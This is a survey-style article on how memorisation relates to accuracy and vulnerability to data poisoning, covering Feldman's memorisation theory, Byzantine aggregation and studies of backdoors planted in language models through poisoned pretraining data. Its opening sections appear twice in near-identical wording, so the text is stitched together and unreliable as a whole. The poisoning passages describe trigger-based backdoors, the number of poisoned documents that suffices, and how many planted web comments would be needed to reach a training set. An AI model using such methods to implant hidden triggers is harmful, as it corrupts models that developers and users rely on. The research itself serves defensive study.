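# Trade-offs between memorisation, accuracy and robustness to data poisoning in machine learning

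## What are memorisation, data poisoning and Byzantine contributors?

Machine-learning models learn from examples, and much of what people expect them to know appears in those examples only once or twice. To get these rare cases right, a model has to rely on those few examples. Data poisoning means inserting, removing or altering training examples to change how the trained model behaves, and it exploits the same reliance.

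Suppose a developer trains a language model on a large scrape of the web. Only one page mentions Ilse Marander, a minor nineteenth-century botanist, and it gives her birthplace as Graz. Nothing else in the data indicates where she was born, so the model can give her birthplace correctly only if it retains that page's information. If an attacker also publishes a page that gives her birthplace as Linz, and the scrape includes it, the data contain one page for each town and nothing else to show which is right.

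The developer wants the model to be accurate on rare questions as well as common ones, and robust enough that a few false pages cannot change its answers. For privacy, the developer also wants it to memorise little, because a model that retains a birthplace from a single page may retain a private phone number in the same way. A model that disregarded anything stated only once would be safe from the Linz page and would leak less, but it could not answer questions about Marander. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani et al., 2022) argues that this conflict is acute for large models, because high accuracy seems to require memorising huge datasets, and ordinary users, some of them fake, write most of what those datasets contain. *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) provides some experimental support for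 a link between accuracy and vulnerability. When several kinds of classifier were attacked on real data, the more accurate ones, such as convolutional neural networks, were more vulnerable. The paper offers memorisation only as a possible interpretation.

### Memorising an example

A training set S is a list of n examples, each a pair of an input x and a label y. In the botanist's case, x is the question and y is "Graz". The learner A is the procedure that turns S into a model h. It includes any random choices made along the way, such as the starting values of a neural network's parameters. Test accuracy is the share of examples h labels correctly among those that come from the same source as S but are not in S.

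Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave what he believed to be the first formal definition of memorising a label. The memorisation score of example i is

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

where S with the superscript \i is the training set without that example, and the probabilities run over the learner's random choices. Suppose that 95% of training runs with the Graz page produce a model that answers "Graz", against 10% of runs without it. The score is 0.85. For a question that thousands of pages answer, the two figures might be 99% and 99%, and the score is zero although the model knows the answer perfectly well. Feldman suggests calling a label memorised when the score exceeds some fixed constant such as 0.5.

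Measuring every memorisation score directly means retraining many times without each example in turn, which takes millions of training runs for 50,000 examples. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated the scores with far fewer runs. They trained a few thousand models, each on a random 70% of the data, and for each example compared the models trained with it to those trained without it. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of the examples scored 0.3 or more. Among the high-scoring examples, they found unusual but valid pictures, outliers and labelling errors.

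Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, collect seven definitions of "memorisation" and complain that researchers often use the word for any fitting or learning. For this subject, the most important distinction is between reproducing text verbatim and the memorisation score, which concerns what one example contributed. Privacy researchers call a string "k-eidetic memorised" if it occurs in at most k training examples and a suitable prompt can extract it verbatim from the model. A model may reproduce a famous speech word for word even though no single copy of the speech has a noticeable memorisation score, because removing one copy leaves hundreds of others. *Counterfactual Memorization* (2021) applies Feldman's idea to text, and counts a document as memorised when the model predicts it accurately if and only if the document was in the training set.

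Overfitting is more closely related to memorisation. A model is usually said to overfit when it does much better on its training data than on new data, and Feldman shows that this gap equals, in expectation, the average memorisation score. If training accuracy is 98% and test accuracy is 75%, the average score is about 0.23. But the textbook use of "overfitting" also implies harm, which "memorisation" does not. According to the long-tail theory, which Feldman introduced in the same work, memorising rare examples can raise test accuracy.

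Memorising is also different from fitting noise, but the memorisation score cannot separate the two because it measures how much a model depends on an example, not whether the example's label is true. In Feldman's analysis, the effect of memorising a wrong label depends on the other examples in the data. If a mislabelled photograph sits among many correctly labelled ones of the same kind, the others reveal the right label, so memorising the wrong one is unnecessary and may do damage. If the mislabelled example is the only one of its kind, memorising it may still be the best policy, as long as the observed label is more likely right than wrong. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that memorising errors may degrade a model when the noise rate is high. Attackers also add noise, but they choose it to achieve a particular effect.

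### What an attacker may change, and to what end

Gao and colleagues classify attackers by whether they can add examples, remove them, flip their labels or replace them outright, with each attacker limited to b examples. Removing a memorised example is enough to damage the model's answer on it, and the memorisation score is exactly the size of that damage. With a score of 0.85, deleting the Graz page cuts the chance of a right answer from 95% to 10%. Relabelling the page does more damage, because it leaves "Linz" as the only answer available. Adding a false page, which is the realistic option on the open web, leaves the true page in place and produces a tie.

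Attackers also have different goals. Instance-targeted poisoning aims to corrupt the prediction on one chosen test input, which the attacker knows and the learner does not. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, give the example of a loan applicant who tampers with a bank's training data so that the model approves his application. Indiscriminate poisoning aims to lower overall accuracy. A backdoor is behaviour learned from poisoned examples that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase, so ordinary testing can miss it. A theorem about one of these goals does not necessarily hold for another, and results also depend on what the attacker knows. Gao and colleagues, for instance, prove different results for attackers who can foresee the learner's random choices and attackers who cannot.

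### A number or a fraction

Theorists and experimenters state the attacker's budget either as a number b of examples or as a fraction η = b/n of the n training examples. Either works for a fixed training set, but the choice matters when the training set grows. Suppose a developer moves from one million documents to 100 million. If an attack needs 0.1% of the data, the attacker must plant 100,000 documents instead of 1,000, so the larger training set protects the model. If the attack needs 250 documents whatever the size of the training set, the attacker needs no more documents than before and has more places to plant them.

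For one simple kind of backdoor, the evidence suggests that success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, increasing the training data in proportion to model size, and planted documents in which a trigger was followed by gibberish. Every model learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when there were 250 such documents, but none did when there were 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

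I think this finding is compatible with a theorem of Gao and colleagues only because the theorem guarantees that some specially built learner will withstand poisoning, not that a language model trained in the standard way will. The guarantee holds for instance-targeted poisoning when the budget grows more slowly than the training set, as a constant 250 does. When the budget is a fixed fraction of the training set, poisoning can drive the error to one for some classes of model.

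## What are memorisation, data poisoning and Byzantine contributors?

Machine-learning models learn from examples, and much of what people expect them to know appears in those examples only once or twice. To be right about rare subjects, a model has to rely on the few examples that cover them. Data poisoning, which means inserting, removing or altering training examples to change what the trained model does, exploits this reliance.

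In an invented case, a developer trains a language model on a large scrape of the web in which only one page mentions Ilse Marander, a minor nineteenth-century botanist. The page gives her birthplace as Graz, and the model can reliably answer a question about her birthplace only if it has retained that information. If the scrape also includes an attacker's page that gives her birthplace as Linz, the data contain one page for each town and no third page to show which is correct.

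The developer wants the model to answer both rare and common questions accurately, and to be robust, so that a few false pages cannot change its answers. To protect privacy, the model should also memorise little, because a model that retains a birthplace from a single page may retain a private phone number in the same way. A model that learned nothing from statements that appear only once would be unaffected by the Linz page and would leak less, but it could not answer questions about Marander.

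El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, argue that this conflict is acute for large models, because high accuracy seems to require memorising huge datasets, and users, some of them fake, write much of that data. In experiments on real data, Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, attacked several kinds of classifier and found that the more accurate ones, such as convolutional neural networks, tended to be more vulnerable to poisoning. They offer memorisation only as a possible interpretation.

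### Memorising an example

A training set S is a list of n examples, each a pair of an input x and a label y. In the botanist's case, x is the question and y is "Graz". The learner A is the whole procedure that turns S into a model h, including random choices such as the starting values of a neural network's parameters. Test accuracy is the share of examples from the same source as S, but not in S, that h labels correctly.

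Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave a formal definition of memorising a label, and knew of no earlier one. The memorisation score of example i is

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

where the S in the second term lacks that example, and the probabilities run over the learner's random choices. Suppose that 95% of training runs with the Graz page produce a model that answers "Graz", against 10% of runs without it. The score is 0.85. For a question that thousands of pages answer, both figures might be 99%, and the score is zero although the model knows the answer perfectly well. Feldman suggests calling a label memorised when the score exceeds some fixed constant such as 0.5.

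Measuring every score directly from this definition means retraining the model many times without each example, which comes to millions of training runs for 50,000 examples. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated the scores with far fewer runs. They trained a few thousand models, each on a random 70% of the data, and for each example compared the models trained with it to those trained without it. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of the examples scored 0.3 or more. The high-scoring examples were a mix of unusual but valid pictures, outliers and labelling errors.

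Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, collect seven definitions of "memorisation" and point out that many researchers use the word for any fitting or learning. The most important distinction here is between the memorisation score and verbatim reproduction of text. Privacy researchers call a string "k-eidetic memorised" if it occurs in at most k training examples and a suitable prompt can extract it from the model. That is a property of the model's output, whereas the memorisation score concerns what one example contributed. A model may reproduce a famous speech word for word even though no single copy of the speech has a noticeable score, because removing one copy leaves hundreds of others. *Counterfactual Memorization* (2021) applies Feldman's idea to text, and counts a document as memorised when the model predicts it accurately if and only if the document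 was in the training set.

Overfitting is more closely related to memorisation. A model is usually said to overfit when it does much better on its training data than on fresh data, and Feldman shows that this gap equals, in expectation, the average memorisation score. If training accuracy is 98% and test accuracy is 75%, the average score is about 0.23. Textbooks also use "overfitting" to imply harm, but under the long-tail theory, which Feldman introduced in the same work, memorising rare examples can raise test accuracy.

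Memorising is also different from fitting noise, but the score cannot separate them because it measures dependence on an example whether or not the label is true. In Feldman's analysis, if a mislabelled photograph is among many correctly labelled ones of the same kind, the others reveal the right label, so memorising the wrong one is unnecessary and may do damage. If it is the only one of its kind, memorising it may still be the best policy, as long as an observed label is more likely to be right than wrong. An attacker can make that condition false. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that even without an attacker, memorising errors may degrade a model when the noise rate is high.

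### What an attacker may change, and to what end

Gao and colleagues classify attackers by whether they can add examples, remove them, flip their labels or replace them. Each attacker can change at most b examples. Changing one can be enough to attack a memorised example successfully. An example's memorisation score is the drop in the model's chance of answering it correctly when that example is removed from the training data. With a score of 0.85, deleting the Graz page cuts that chance from 95% to 10%. Relabelling the page does more damage because it leaves "Linz" as the only answer in the training data. Adding a page, the most realistic option on the open web, leaves the true page in place and produces a tie between the two answers.

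Attackers also have different goals. In instance-targeted poisoning, the attacker tries to change the model's prediction on one test input, which the attacker knows and the learner does not. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, give the example of a loan applicant who tampers with a bank's training data so that the model approves his own application. In indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker tries to lower overall accuracy. A backdoor is behaviour learned from poisoned examples that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as an odd phrase. Ordinary testing can miss a backdoor because the model otherwise behaves normally. A theorem about one of these goals need not hold for another. Results also depend on what the attacker knows. Gao and colleagues, for example, prove different results for attackers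 who can foresee the learner's random choices and those who cannot.

### A number or a fraction

The budget can be a number b of examples or a fraction η = b/n of the training set. The two are interchangeable for a fixed training set, but not when the training set grows. Suppose a developer moves from one million documents to 100 million. If an attack needs 0.1% of the data, the attacker must plant 100,000 documents instead of 1,000, so the larger training set makes the attack harder. If the attack needs 250 documents regardless of the training set's size, the attacker has more places to plant the same number of documents.

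The evidence suggests that the success of a simple backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, increasing the training data in proportion to model size. They planted documents in which a trigger was followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger; with 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

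This does not contradict a theorem of Gao and colleagues, which shows that learning can survive instance-targeted poisoning when the attacker's budget grows more slowly than the training set, as a constant 250 does. When the budget is a fixed fraction of the training set, poisoning can raise the error to one for some classes of model. The theorem assumes a different goal for the attacker, and it establishes only that some specially built learner survives, not that the standard way of training a language model does.

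Indiscriminate poisoning behaves differently. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse language models predict clean text as the poisoned fraction ε rises, and found the relative loss close to a power law, Cε^a. On such a law, doubling the clean data around a fixed number of poisoned examples roughly halves ε and shrinks the damage by a factor of about 2^a, so dilution helps. (The exponent drifts with model size and training time, which makes extrapolation risky.)

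Adding clean data can make a backdoor more effective. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers that another copy of the model had written when instructed to answer in German. Every prompt in this set contained the name Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists without the name, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael, although the poisoned share of the data had fallen from 100% to below 5%. Their explanation is that the clean lists provide a contrast, so training can link German to the name rather than to the task. A minimum number of poisoned examples was still necessary, but neither their number nor their share determined the outcome alone.

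More complex behaviour may also require more poisoned data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), at poisoning rates of 0.01% and 0.0005%, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after the final stage of training. That experiment used a single random seed, and at a given corpus size a lower rate also means fewer poisoned examples, so it does not refute the finding that the number of poisoned examples needed is nearly constant.

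Developers filter the data they collect, so an attacker has to plant more documents than the number that reach the training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment planted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of reaching the final training data. At that rate, getting 250 documents into the training set would take about 190,000 attempts; the paper gives a range of 100,000 to a million pages. Posting that many comments by hand would take a great deal of work, but a script could do it easily.

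### Contributors, gradients and the average

The cases so far involve one developer who holds all the data. In distributed training, many contributors each hold their own data, and a central server combines their work in rounds. The server sends the current parameters to every contributor. Each contributor uses its own data to compute a gradient, which lists, for each parameter, how fast the model's error would rise if that parameter increased. The server averages the gradients, moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction, and starts the next round.

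A Byzantine contributor is a participant who may send anything. The term comes from distributed computing, and *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) lists causes such as software and hardware bugs, poisoned data and hostile players. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) gives a one-line proof that averaging cannot withstand even one Byzantine contributor. If an attacker wants the average of n gradients to equal some vector U, it sends n times U minus the sum of the others. For example, if nine honest contributors each send 2, an attacker who wants an average of −5 sends −68, because (18 − 68)/10 is −5. The proof assumes the attacker knows what the others send, but an attacker without that knowledge can still distort the average by sending a huge number. The same argument works for any weighted sum in which the attacker's weight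 is not zero.

The −68 would have little effect on a median. Taking the median is the simplest case of robust aggregation, which replaces the average with a rule that limits the effect of outliers. Every such rule needs honest contributors to outnumber Byzantine ones, but on an open platform an attacker may be able to add fake accounts, or Sybils, which are multiple identities controlled by a single attacker. Where signing up is free, an attacker can deprive 100 real contributors of their majority by registering 100 fake accounts. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a figure of 6 billion fake accounts that Facebook removed in 2019. Theorists often exclude such accounts by assumption. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019), for example, assumes that honest machines can authenticate the source of every message.

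Heterogeneity, the extent to which honest contributors' data and therefore their preferred models differ, makes the problem worse. El-Mhamdi and colleagues observe that people complete "the greatest of all time tennis player is" with different names, and collecting more data won't remove this disagreement. Small samples add further differences, even among people who agree on everything. If the gradient for each of a model's d parameters has standard deviation σ across examples, a contributor with m examples sends an average gradient that typically differs from the true one by σ√(d/m). With a million parameters and 100 examples, that difference is 100σ.

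False gradients are harder to detect when honest contributors disagree. Suppose ten contributors, at most two of them Byzantine, each send the server one number, and eight send 1 while two send 9. The two who sent 9 may be attackers, in which case the honest average is 1. Or they may be honest speakers of a rare dialect, and two of those who sent 1 may be attackers trying to suppress their influence, in which case the honest average is 3. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so any single estimate it chooses is wrong by at least 1 in one of them. If honest contributors were guaranteed to send nearly equal numbers, the server could discard the 9s. Theorists express such a guarantee as a bound on gradient dissimilarity, which is the spread of the honest gradients.

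### What an impossibility result claims

The same reasoning applies to the botanist's birthplace. Suppose the two pages differ only in the name of the town, and either could be false. A learner produces a model that answers "Graz" with probability p. The model errs with probability 1 − p if Graz is right and with probability p if Linz is right. At least one of these probabilities is a half or more, so no algorithm can guarantee an error probability below a half. The argument no longer applies if the developer can make a stronger assumption, for example that the Graz page is reliable because it is in an archive the developer has reason to trust.

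Most impossibility results in this field show that, under stated assumptions, for every learner of a given kind there is some data distribution or attack that defeats it. Some cover only a narrow kind of learner. Blanchard and colleagues' proof, for example, covers weighted sums and does not apply to medians. Hanneke and colleagues prove a much broader result. For any nontrivial class of classifiers, they construct a distribution of examples on which an attacker who replaces a fraction η of the training set can raise any learner's error on targeted inputs to the order of η times the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

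Such a worst-case result proves that a bad distribution exists, but gives no evidence that photographs or web pages resemble it. Feldman's theorem about the need for memorisation instead concerns the average case. He draws the frequencies of rare and common cases at random from a prior and computes the learner's expected error over that prior, with no attacker present. The distribution that Hanneke and colleagues build to defeat every learner need not resemble the data that Feldman's theorem describes, so the two results do not by themselves imply that every accurate model of natural data is open to poisoning.

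## When does accurate learning require memorisation?

How much a model gains by memorising a rare example depends on how often similar examples will appear. Suppose a training set of 10,000 bird photographs includes one heron seen from directly above. If one in 10,000 new photographs shows a heron from above, a model that learns the label from this picture gains about 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. If only one in 100 million does, it gains almost nothing. The training set contains a single such picture in either case, so the learner cannot tell how much memorising it will help. Feldman calls fairly rare examples "atypical" and vanishingly rare ones "outliers", and argues that a learner can benefit from the atypical ones only by memorising the outliers as well.

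### The cost of ignoring what appears once

The simplest version of Feldman's model treats each of N subpopulations as a single point with one correct label. A list of possible frequencies, the prior π, describes how common subpopulations tend to be. Each subpopulation gets a random frequency from the list, and the frequencies are then rescaled to add up to one. A second prior, F, generates the labels independently of the frequencies. The learner A receives n labelled examples but does not know the frequencies. For every such learner,

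$$\overline{\mathrm{err}}(\pi,\mathcal F,A)\;\ge\;\mathrm{opt}(\pi,\mathcal F)+\mathbf E\Big[\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\tau_\ell\cdot \mathrm{errn}_S(A,\ell)\Big],\qquad \tau_\ell=\frac{\mathbf E_\alpha\big[\alpha^{\ell+1}(1-\alpha)^{n-\ell}\big]}{\mathbf E_\alpha\big[\alpha^{\ell}(1-\alpha)^{n-\ell}\big]}$$

The left-hand side is the learner's expected error on new examples, averaged over the random frequencies, labels and training sets. The term opt is the lowest expected error any algorithm can reach. It is above zero because even the best algorithm has to guess about subpopulations it has never seen. The term errn is the number of subpopulations that appear exactly ℓ times in the training set S and that the trained model still labels wrongly. In the formula for τ, α is a subpopulation's frequency, and τ_ℓ is its expected frequency after it appears ℓ times in n examples.

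The proof uses the fact that labels carry no information about frequencies, so a subpopulation seen ℓ times has expected frequency τ_ℓ whatever its label. A wrong answer on it adds exactly τ_ℓ to the expected error. The best algorithm therefore repeats every label it has seen and guesses the most likely label everywhere else. Labelling the training examples any other way adds the error given by the sum. The main quantity of interest is τ₁, the expected error added by a wrong answer on a "singleton", an example whose subpopulation appears only once.

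Feldman illustrates this uncertainty with a prior that has just two frequencies. For 10,000 training examples, the prior contains 5,000 subpopulations with a frequency of one in 10,000 and 50 million with a frequency of one in 100 million, so each group makes up half the data. A typical training set then has about 6,840 singletons, made up of 1,840 atypical examples from the first group and 5,000 outliers from the second. A singleton therefore has a 27% chance of being atypical, which makes τ₁ about 0.27/10,000. In a problem with two equally likely labels, a learner that guesses on all the singletons loses about nine percentage points of accuracy. The outliers contribute almost none of that loss, so a learner that knew the true frequencies could safely ignore them.

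Subpopulations in real data have many different frequencies. A common model of such long-tailed data is the Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most frequent subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are singletons (the only example from their subpopulation), and each one the learner fails to fit adds at least 0.47/n to its error, where n is the number of examples. Feldman calculates that with ten classes, the optimal error is about 15%, and a learner that does not fit the singletons well has an error about seven percentage points higher.

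So far the argument shows that a learner must fit its singletons. Fitting a label requires memorising it only when the rest of the data do not reveal it. The learner's error on a training example equals the error it would have made without that example, minus the memorisation score. If the other data give a one-in-ten chance of the right label, a learner whose scores never exceed 0.5 gets at most 60% of its singletons right. Feldman works out what this cap costs for ten classes and a Zipf prior, when no label can be predicted from the others:

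| Subpopulations | Training examples | Lowest achievable error | Extra error from the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

With 5,000 subpopulations, going from 10,000 to 50,000 examples cuts the cost by more than half. If the number of subpopulations also grows fivefold, the cost barely moves. A larger scrape of the web therefore reduces the need to memorise only to the extent that it brings more examples of known subjects rather than new rare subjects. The cost also falls unevenly. When Feldman combines the first two problems in the table into one dataset, with the smaller group supplying a sixth of the examples, that group loses more than twice as much accuracy as the larger one. (The same calculation applies to differentially private training, which limits memorisation by design.)

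### Conditions for the theorem

The accuracy lost by ignoring singletons depends on how much of the data comes from subpopulations with frequencies around 1/n, not on the number of singletons alone. Feldman proves that τ₁ becomes negligible if there is a wide enough gap in the frequencies around that value. Suppose again that there are 10,000 examples and that vanishingly rare subpopulations make up half the data. If every other subpopulation is common enough to appear about 22 times or more, the training set may contain thousands of singletons, but a learner that ignores them all loses at most about 0.01 percentage points of accuracy.

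The learner must also be unable to work out the rare labels in some other way. If it finds a rule connecting a rare case to common ones, it can fit the rare case's label without memorising it. Feldman's argument applies whether there is no pattern to find, as with birthplaces, or the pattern is too hard to compute. The result still holds in a weaker form when some labels are wrong. If the observed label of a singleton is more likely to be true than any alternative by a margin κ, not fitting it increases the expected error by κτ₁.

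Real photographs almost never repeat pixel for pixel, so any accurate classifier could be altered to misclassify every exact training image with practically no change in its accuracy on new images. Feldman therefore has to assume that a learner treats similar inputs similarly. Specifically, the distributions of its predictions on a training example and on a random member of the same subpopulation may differ by at most 1 − λ in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The extra error from not fitting training examples is then multiplied by λ. He proves that the assumption holds for nearest-neighbour classifiers on well-separated clusters and for certain linear classifiers in high dimensions. For deep networks, he argues only that it is likely to hold.

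### Testing the theory on photographs

Nobody can observe the prior over frequencies, so Feldman and Zhang tested the theory's consequences, starting from memorisation scores they had already estimated. To estimate them, they trained networks on random subsets of the data, using 2,000 networks for ImageNet and 4,000 each for CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits).

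In the first experiment, removing the 32% of ImageNet examples with memorisation scores of at least 0.3 lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random examples lowered it by 2.6 points. This fits the theory but is weak evidence, because the difference is under one point and removing a photograph takes away everything the network could learn from it, including features it shares with other photographs.

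The theory also predicts that a memorised example should help with particular test examples from its own subpopulation. Feldman and Zhang measured how much including a training example in the training set changed the chance of a correct answer on a test example, and called this its influence. They looked for pairs with the same label in which the training example had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test example. ImageNet had 1,641 such pairs, involving 1,462 test images, of which 1,298 were paired with only one training image. MNIST had only 35 pairs, as expected for a dataset with little variety and many examples of each digit.

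On CIFAR-100, they retrained the network without the training images in these pairs, at most 1,015 of the 50,000. Test accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. On the 888 test images in the pairs, it fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop. This matches the theory's prediction that each memorised example helps with a few similar cases and has little effect on anything else.

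Influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or from photographs taken in the same session, so part of the benefit reflects careless data collection. However, more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and those pairs mostly showed similar pictures from different sources. The experiment also found no test-set partner for at least 94% of the 18,099 CIFAR-100 images with memorisation scores above 0.25. Many of these images may be useless, but the experiment would miss most of the useful ones too, because a subpopulation that supplies one image in 50,000 has less than a one-in-five chance of appearing among 10,000 test images. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, likewise describes a continuum in which models are likely to memorise all tail examples but only some of these affect any test example.

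### Retaining whole examples

Memorising which of ten classes an example belongs to takes 3.3 bits, far less than memorising a photograph or a page of text. In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) asked whether an accurate model may also have to retain the inputs, including details irrelevant to the task, such as a social security number in a text. They constructed problems in which every sufficiently accurate learner must encode nearly all the information in a large subset of its training examples, whatever the training algorithm or class of models.

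Memorisation can be measured by mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the model reduces uncertainty about the training set. In one learning problem, each input is a string of d bits. The strings in a cluster agree at a small hidden set of positions, whose size is on the order of √d up to logarithmic factors, and are random everywhere else. An accurate model trained on n examples must hold a constant fraction of all nd bits.

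Suppose that 10,000-bit strings from the same cluster always match at 400 hidden positions and match elsewhere only by chance. A learner that has stored one string can recognise another from its cluster by counting the positions at which the two agree. An unrelated string agrees at about 5,000 positions, give or take 50, and a string from the same cluster at about 5,200, so the learner can usually tell them apart. But it can't tell from a single string which 400 positions are relevant. If it keeps 1,000 positions at random, only about 40 of them are relevant. The expected counts fall to 500 and 520, with a random variation of about 16, so the learner makes frequent mistakes. It does much better by keeping most of the string, even though 96% of the string is irrelevant. This calculation covers only learners that discard positions, but Brown and colleagues' theorem also rules out any cleverer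 way of compressing the string to a small fraction of its size.

The theorem depends on an artificial kind of cluster made of bit strings, and it applies only when the learner has seen a single example of the cluster. In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) set out to remove both limitations. Their bounds cover more natural clusters and any moderate number of examples.

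The proof traces information from a new example to the model. To recognise a new member of a cluster with an error of at most a third, the model must contain at least some constant amount of information about that member, which can come only from the training examples in the same cluster. Ordinary data processing inequalities establish that processing never adds information, and the strong version also establishes that at most a fraction ρ of it survives a noisy step. Because two members of a cluster resemble each other only faintly, ρ is small, so the model must contain at least on the order of 1/ρ bits of information about the training examples.

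Some of those bits describe the cluster itself, and learning them is the purpose of training. Feldman and colleagues subtract them and call the remainder excess memorisation:

$$I(A(S);S\mid\theta)=\Omega\!\left(\frac{1-s}{\rho}\right)$$

Here I is mutual information, θ describes the true cluster, s is the fraction corresponding to ρ for the step from θ to the training examples, and Ω means "at least a constant multiple of".

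How quickly the required number of excess bits falls with more examples depends on the cluster. When members scatter around a centre in a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud of d dimensions, a learner with n examples must retain on the order of d/n excess bits. Averaging the examples cancels some of their noise, so the learner needs fewer dimensions to recognise a new member. For Brown and colleagues' bit strings, the requirement falls much faster, as d/2^(2n), up to logarithmic factors. Each additional string lets the learner rule out about half of the remaining irrelevant positions, which roughly doubles the share of remaining positions that are relevant. The number of positions needed is inversely proportional to the square of that share, so each additional string cuts it to about a quarter. For d = 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, five examples reduce the requirement to 2,000 bits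 for the Gaussian cluster and about 10 for the bit strings.

For the Gaussian problem, Feldman and colleagues also found simple algorithms that come within logarithmic factors of the bound for up to about √d examples. In that range, a learner can memorise substantially less only by using more examples of the cluster or giving up accuracy. In a mixture of many clusters, those in the long tail, with the fewest examples, contribute most to the total memorisation.

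These problems are linked to language models by analogy. Feldman and colleagues point out that a language model classifies contexts by their next word and that its internal representation places similar contexts close together, so natural text resembles a mixture of clusters. They acknowledge that real clusters may not have a simple form. The theorems do not establish how many bits a language model must retain about a page such as the one on Marander.

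### What happens when a network memorises less

Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, kept the training data intact and made it harder for the network to memorise the data. They gave every training image an additional, random label and attached a small output layer to predict that label from the network's internal representation. A random label is unrelated to what the image shows, so the layer can succeed only if the representation retains details that identify individual images. On ImageNet, it predicted about 70% of the random labels by the end of ordinary training. The researchers then penalised the network whenever the random labels were predictable.

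On ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet in which some classes have very few training images, the penalised network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 images. Accuracy on larger classes sometimes rose and sometimes fell. This supports the long-tail theory, although the penalty was ten times as strong as the one that worked best on the full dataset. In a control experiment on ordinary ImageNet, Becker and colleagues reshuffled the random labels in every round of training so that no network could memorise them. Strong penalties still lowered accuracy, so some of the damage to rare classes may be a side effect of the penalty rather than a result of reduced memorisation.

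On the full ImageNet dataset, a moderate penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 points to 68.5%. The penalty also helped when the researchers added wrong labels to the training data. The benefit disappeared when they trained on smaller portions of ImageNet, even though those networks memorised more. On CIFAR-100, the penalty lowered test accuracy. Duplicates explain part of that loss, since accuracy fell less on a version of the dataset whose test set contains no copies of training images. Becker and colleagues suggest that memorisation helps where examples are too sparse to show what a class has in common, and hurts where they are plentiful.

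There is less evidence on text. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) describes itself as the first empirical test of the long-tail theory on language tasks, and notes that earlier work on machine translation assumed the theory without testing it. When Becker and colleagues applied their penalty to a language model that sorted Yahoo Answers questions by topic, accuracy did not improve.

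In Feldman's model, a memorised example helps only with its own subpopulation, but *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorisation can also help a model combine rare features. A model that has memorised a photograph of a rare bird and a photograph of something else from an unusual angle might recognise the bird from that angle, even though no training photograph shows it that way. If so, the excess-error bound understates how much forgetting increases error. The CIFAR-100 experiment showed little sign of such a wider benefit, but it was a poor test of composition because Feldman and Zhang had chosen to remove images that strongly affected individual test images.

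### How far the necessity extends

These results do not show that every accurate model has to memorise. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* accepts the theorems but considers it unclear how far they apply to typical datasets. The accuracy a model loses by not memorising depends on how much of the training set consists of subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n and labels that cannot be predicted from the rest of the data. No one has measured this proportion for a web-scale training set.

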